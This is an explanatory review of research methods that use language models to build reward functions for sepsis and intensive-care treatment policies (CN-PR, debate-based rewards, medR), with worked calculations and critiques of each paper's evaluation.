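When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of the stay. The summary describes complications and recovery, which a survival reward does not measure. The 2026 method CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards) turns these summaries into a reward for sepsis treatment.

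The CN-PR team used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, the parts of each summary that interpret the patient's illness, including the course in hospital and condition at discharge. They also supplied the first SOFA score, the length of stay in intensive care and whether the patient was on dialysis. The model graded each stay from 1 to 5:

| Grade | Meaning |
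|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid or possibly avoidable decline |
| 2 | Died after a prolonged or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting complications or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1 for how much information it contained about sepsis treatment. In one example, a patient briefly needed norepinephrine, had two coronary stents placed and went home with chronic heart failure. His grade was 4, and the summary's relevance score was 0.82.

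The next step converts grades into comparisons. If patient i has a higher grade than patient j, the reward should give patient i the higher return. A neural network assigns a reward to each four-hour step from the patient's state and treatment, and the rewards add up to a return R. The **Bradley–Terry model**, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two returns into the probability that the first stay is better:

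P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

With returns of 4 and 2, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the graded order more likely, by reducing the loss

w × ln[1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))]

The weight w is the difference in grades times the two relevance scores. The margin m also increases with the difference in grades, so the network has to separate a 5 from a 1 more widely than a 5 from a 4. For grades of 5 and 2 with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8, w is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. If m is 1, the loss is 2.16 × ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.68.

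After training, the team cut off extreme step rewards and passed the rest through tanh to keep them between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of individual step rewards but not always the order of patients' total rewards. For example, rewards of 3 and −1 total 2, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 total 1, but after a simple tanh the totals are about 0.23 and 0.92. The reward used to train the policy can therefore rank patients differently from the comparisons it was learned from.

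### What the grades measure

Three clinicians independently graded 150 of the summaries. The team measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. Agreement on relevance was weaker, at 0.661 and 0.684 respectively.

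This is good evidence that the language model grades summaries much as doctors do. But the clinicians read the same summaries and used the same scale, so the agreement can't show that the summaries describe the treatment fairly. The new proxy is the wording of a note written by someone who already knew the patient's outcome. A doctor may describe a death as inevitable because the illness was overwhelming or because it looks that way in hindsight, and that wording can move the patient from grade 1 to grade 2.

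Some grades also reflect the patient's prior health more than the quality of care. The instructions direct the model towards grade 2 for deaths in patients who were already in very poor health, such as those with metastatic cancer. Two patients who died after equally good treatment could therefore receive different grades because one already had metastatic cancer.

Confounding by indication can enter the reward itself. Suppose the data on the 2,000 invented patients from earlier omit severity, and the summaries report only whether each patient survived. Among pairs of a treated and an untreated patient with different outcomes, the untreated patient is the survivor in 73%. A plain Bradley–Terry model would therefore give the treatment a reward about 1 point lower than no treatment, although the treatment saves lives.

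This bias should be smaller in CN-PR, whose network takes 48 variables as input, including SOFA. Its reward fell as doses rose in patients with SOFA scores below 5, while moderate doses scored better than minimal ones in patients with scores above 15. The team regards this as a clinically plausible trade-off, but the pattern could also partly reflect doctors giving high doses to patients who were sicker than their SOFA scores indicated.

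### Why the survival reward scores only −0.64

The CN-PR team compared rewards by correlating each patient's total reward with several outcomes. The correlation with death was −0.57 for CN-PR, −0.63 for the SOFA and lactate reward, and −0.64 for the survival reward. The last figure looks strange, because a reward that is positive for every survivor and negative for every death should predict death perfectly.

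The explanation lies in the measure, Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks patients by total reward, but death has only two values, so the two rankings can't match completely if patients with the same outcome have different totals. Suppose a fraction p of patients die, every death ranks below every survivor, and no totals are tied. The average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is p/2 for deaths and (1 + p)/2 for survivors, always half a unit apart. The covariance between rank and death therefore has a size of p(1 − p)/2. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √[p(1 − p)] and √(1/12), gives the largest possible correlation:

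√[3p(1 − p)]

In the Boston data, 3,877 of 25,370 patients died, so p is 0.153 and the limit is 0.62. In a second database, from Amsterdam, 966 of 4,404 died, so the limit is 0.72. The reported correlations for the survival reward were slightly larger in absolute value, at 0.64 and 0.76.

Ties can account for the excess. The team doesn't explain how it added up the rewards, but if it discounted the final reward, survivors with records of the same length would have identical totals. A tied group of about 37% of patients would raise the limit to 0.64 in Boston, and one of about 48% would raise it to 0.76 in Amsterdam. Patients in Amsterdam stayed longer, so more of them probably had full-length records. Without discounting, all survivors would share one total and all patients who died another, and the correlation would be exactly −1.

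The ceiling explains most of the puzzle, so a correlation of −0.64 doesn't mean the survival reward tracks death badly. CN-PR's −0.57 is also fairly close to the ceiling, but it is weaker than −0.64, so the paper's claim that CN-PR had stronger associations with outcomes than the other rewards is wrong for death. The claim is right for organ-support-free days, where the correlation was 0.48 for CN-PR and 0.38 for the survival reward.

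### What the CN-PR policy achieved

The team trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm and settings. To avoid comparing returns under different rewards, they measured how far each patient's actual doses were from those each policy recommended. They then related this distance to outcomes, adjusting for age, SOFA, other illnesses, lactate, ventilation and the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure.

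The table shows the change in each outcome associated with one standard deviation more distance from the policy.

| Outcome | CN-PR | Survival reward | SOFA and lactate | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death in hospital | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| Organ-support-free days out of 7 | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | −4.2 |
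| Fluid per four-hour step, mL | +61 | +18 | +17 | +15 |
| Vasopressor per four-hour step, µg | +4.9 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

For CN-PR, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with 62% higher odds of death, about the same as for the survival reward. CN-PR had the strongest associations with recovery and with lower doses. The team concludes that CN-PR matches the survival reward on mortality and aligns better with recovery, using less treatment.

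The evidence for lower doses follows almost automatically from a policy that recommends them, because patients on high doses are then far from its advice by definition. The same problem affects the recovery measures, because a patient on a vasopressor can't have an organ-support-free day and counts as still in shock. A policy that often recommends no vasopressor will agree best with the doctors of patients who didn't need one.

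The random policy shows that the adjustment doesn't remove this problem. It picks dose levels at random, yet patients whose doses differed more from its recommendations came out of shock about four hours sooner. This is probably because random dose levels average out near the middle of the scale, far from the doses of patients who need no drugs. The team describes the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, but four hours is close to the five hours for the survival policy.

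The evaluation also overlaps with the grading, because both consider where patients went after discharge. The language model grades under instructions that discharge to home generally reflects good recovery, although location alone should not decide the grade. CN-PR again did best on a score for discharge destination, one of the outcomes used to compare policies.

In Amsterdam, CN-PR's advantage over the survival reward in organ-support-free days shrank (−0.59 against −0.52), and the confidence intervals overlapped. The association with fluid remained much stronger. When the team shuffled the grades among patients and retrained the reward, the correlations with outcomes almost disappeared. This shows that the grades contain information about outcomes, but not that following the policy would improve outcomes. The team acknowledges that its results are associations, that confounding may remain,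 and that the reward can inherit biases from doctors' notes or the language model. The team recommends testing the system in hospitals, without acting on its advice, before relying on it.

### Rewarding decisions that win a debate

A clinician who has to approve a treatment may want reasons for it. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) therefore adds a reward for decisions that can be justified with evidence from the patient's record.

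At each step, two programs debate the new policy's treatment and that of a baseline policy trained on survival and SOFA. They take turns revealing facts from the patient's record, such as a lactate level, until they have revealed six of its 44 features. A neural network acting as judge sees only those six and decides which treatment has better support. The new policy earns 5 points if its treatment wins and loses 5 if it loses. The final reward is

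r = (1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × debate reward

Here λ sets how much the debate counts. As λ rose, the judge preferred the new policy's decisions more often, but the policy's estimated performance fell somewhat. Sukovic and Radanovic found the policy competitive even at λ = 1, when only the debate counted.

A model, rather than a clinician, judged these debates. The team trained this judge with a Bradley–Terry model on artificial preferences in which the doctor's recorded treatment always beat a randomly chosen alternative. The new proxy therefore rewards whatever persuades a judge trained to favor doctors' choices, so it reflects doctors' habits much as inverse reinforcement learning does.

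With six features chosen at random, the judge picked the doctor's treatment 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to nearly 90% when a trained program chose features to support the doctor's treatment, but that program had been given the right answer. A harder test added an opponent trained to mislead the judge. Accuracy fell to 38% if the first program had been trained without an opponent, but stayed at about 85% if it had been trained by debating. This is good evidence that training by debate leads programs to choose features that are harder to rebut.

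The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In the sepsis records that Nanayakkara and colleagues used, doctors gave vasopressors in only 17% of patient states. If that share is similar here, a judge could be right about 83% of the time without considering the patient, by preferring any treatment without a vasopressor to any treatment with one and guessing when both or neither include one. Telling a doctor's choice from a random one is also much easier than choosing between two plausible doses.

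Sukovic and Radanovic accept that real preferences would vary between clinicians. They also warn that human judges may favour conclusions they already believe, especially under time pressure, and that the debating programs could learn to exploit this bias. They advise checking the judge's accuracy before training a policy on its verdicts.

### Reward code written by a language model

Xu and colleagues, in *MEDR*, asked language models to write the reward as a computer program. Their method, medR, first gives a model statistics about each measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model repeatedly selects the most important measurements, a majority vote settles the list, and clinicians check it. The model then writes several candidate rewards of the form

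r = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

The potential Φ is high when measurements are normal and recent, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. C is a penalty that rises with the dose.

Three measures select the final reward from the candidates:

- **Survival** is the correlation of a patient's total reward with a score that combines survival and a stable SOFA.
- **Confidence** is higher when totals are lower for patients whose measurements are out of date.
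- **Competence** is the correlation of the total with improvement in the measurements, minus a penalty for the doses used.

An algorithm keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three measures, then picks the one closest to the ideal.

The survival score, as printed, adds 1 for survival to the share of time SOFA stays close to its starting value, so improvement lowers the score as much as deterioration does. If "close" means less than one point away, the invented patient whose SOFA goes 8, 9, 9, 7, 6 scores 1.2, but she would have scored 2 had she stayed at 8. Xu and colleagues describe the measure as penalising increases in SOFA, so the formula may be a misprint.

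Their sample code for sepsis has a more serious problem. Unless treatment shortens the stay, the best policy under its reward is almost never to treat. The potential lies between 0 and 1 and halves every 48 hours, steps last an hour, and the discount factor is 0.99. As with potential-based shaping, all the potential terms cancel except the first and last. After 72 hours, decay and discounting limit the last term to 0.35 × 0.49, or 0.17, which is the most a treatment can add to the total reward by making the patient healthier. The reward subtracts 0.0625 for each hour on the lowest vasopressor dose, so three hours at the start subtract 0.19.

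Xu and colleagues argue that the shrinking potential forces a policy to stabilise patients early. But any reward for early improvement disappears as the potential shrinks, unless the record ends first. They deliberately gave up the guarantee that shaping preserves the original goal, because they consider mortality too noisy as a training reward and use survival only to select among candidates. In the sample code, this leaves the penalty for treatment as almost the whole goal. The printed code also uses an undefined quantity, so it wouldn't run, and the experiments may have used a different version.

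The team tested medR on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. The table shows estimates from weighted importance sampling, where higher is better.

| Task | Doctors | Survival reward | Best reward other than medR | medR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.5 | −45.3 | −13.1 (SOFA) | −12.4 |
| Ventilation | −56.9 | −31.1 | −20.7 (language model scores steps) | −19.0 |
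| Dialysis | −87.6 | −35.0 | −35.0 (survival) | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues report that medR scored 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the doctors. These percentages mean little, because adding a constant to every score would change them without changing any treatment. medR's lead over the best alternative in each task is small, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Xu and colleagues scored the policies with a separate reward, generated by the language model DeepSeek-R1 and not used in training. This avoids judging each policy by its own reward, but it uses one language model's criteria for good treatment to test another's. If DeepSeek-R1's reward also penalises high doses, medR has an advantage unrelated to survival. A comparison with a policy that never treats would have helped to check this, but Xu and colleagues didn't include one.

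Xu and colleagues also tried using a language model as a direct judge. The model was given the whole stay, including whether the patient lived, and divided +15 or −15 among the steps it rated as decisive. They conclude that language models are unsuited to this role, partly because knowing the outcome biases their judgement of earlier decisions. The same objection applies to CN-PR, whose model is also given the outcome before it grades patients. Yet direct judging gave the best result on ventilation apart from medR, so the experiment doesn't settle whether language models are unsuited to the role.

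In medR, a language model determines which measurements the proxy reward treats as healthy and how heavily it penalizes treatment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward can inherit biases from the model's training data or the wording of the instructions, and they call for human oversight and prospective tests before clinical use. Clinicians and engineers can, however, inspect a reward written as code. In the sepsis example, they could find the problem before training by calculating the return of a policy that never treats anyone.
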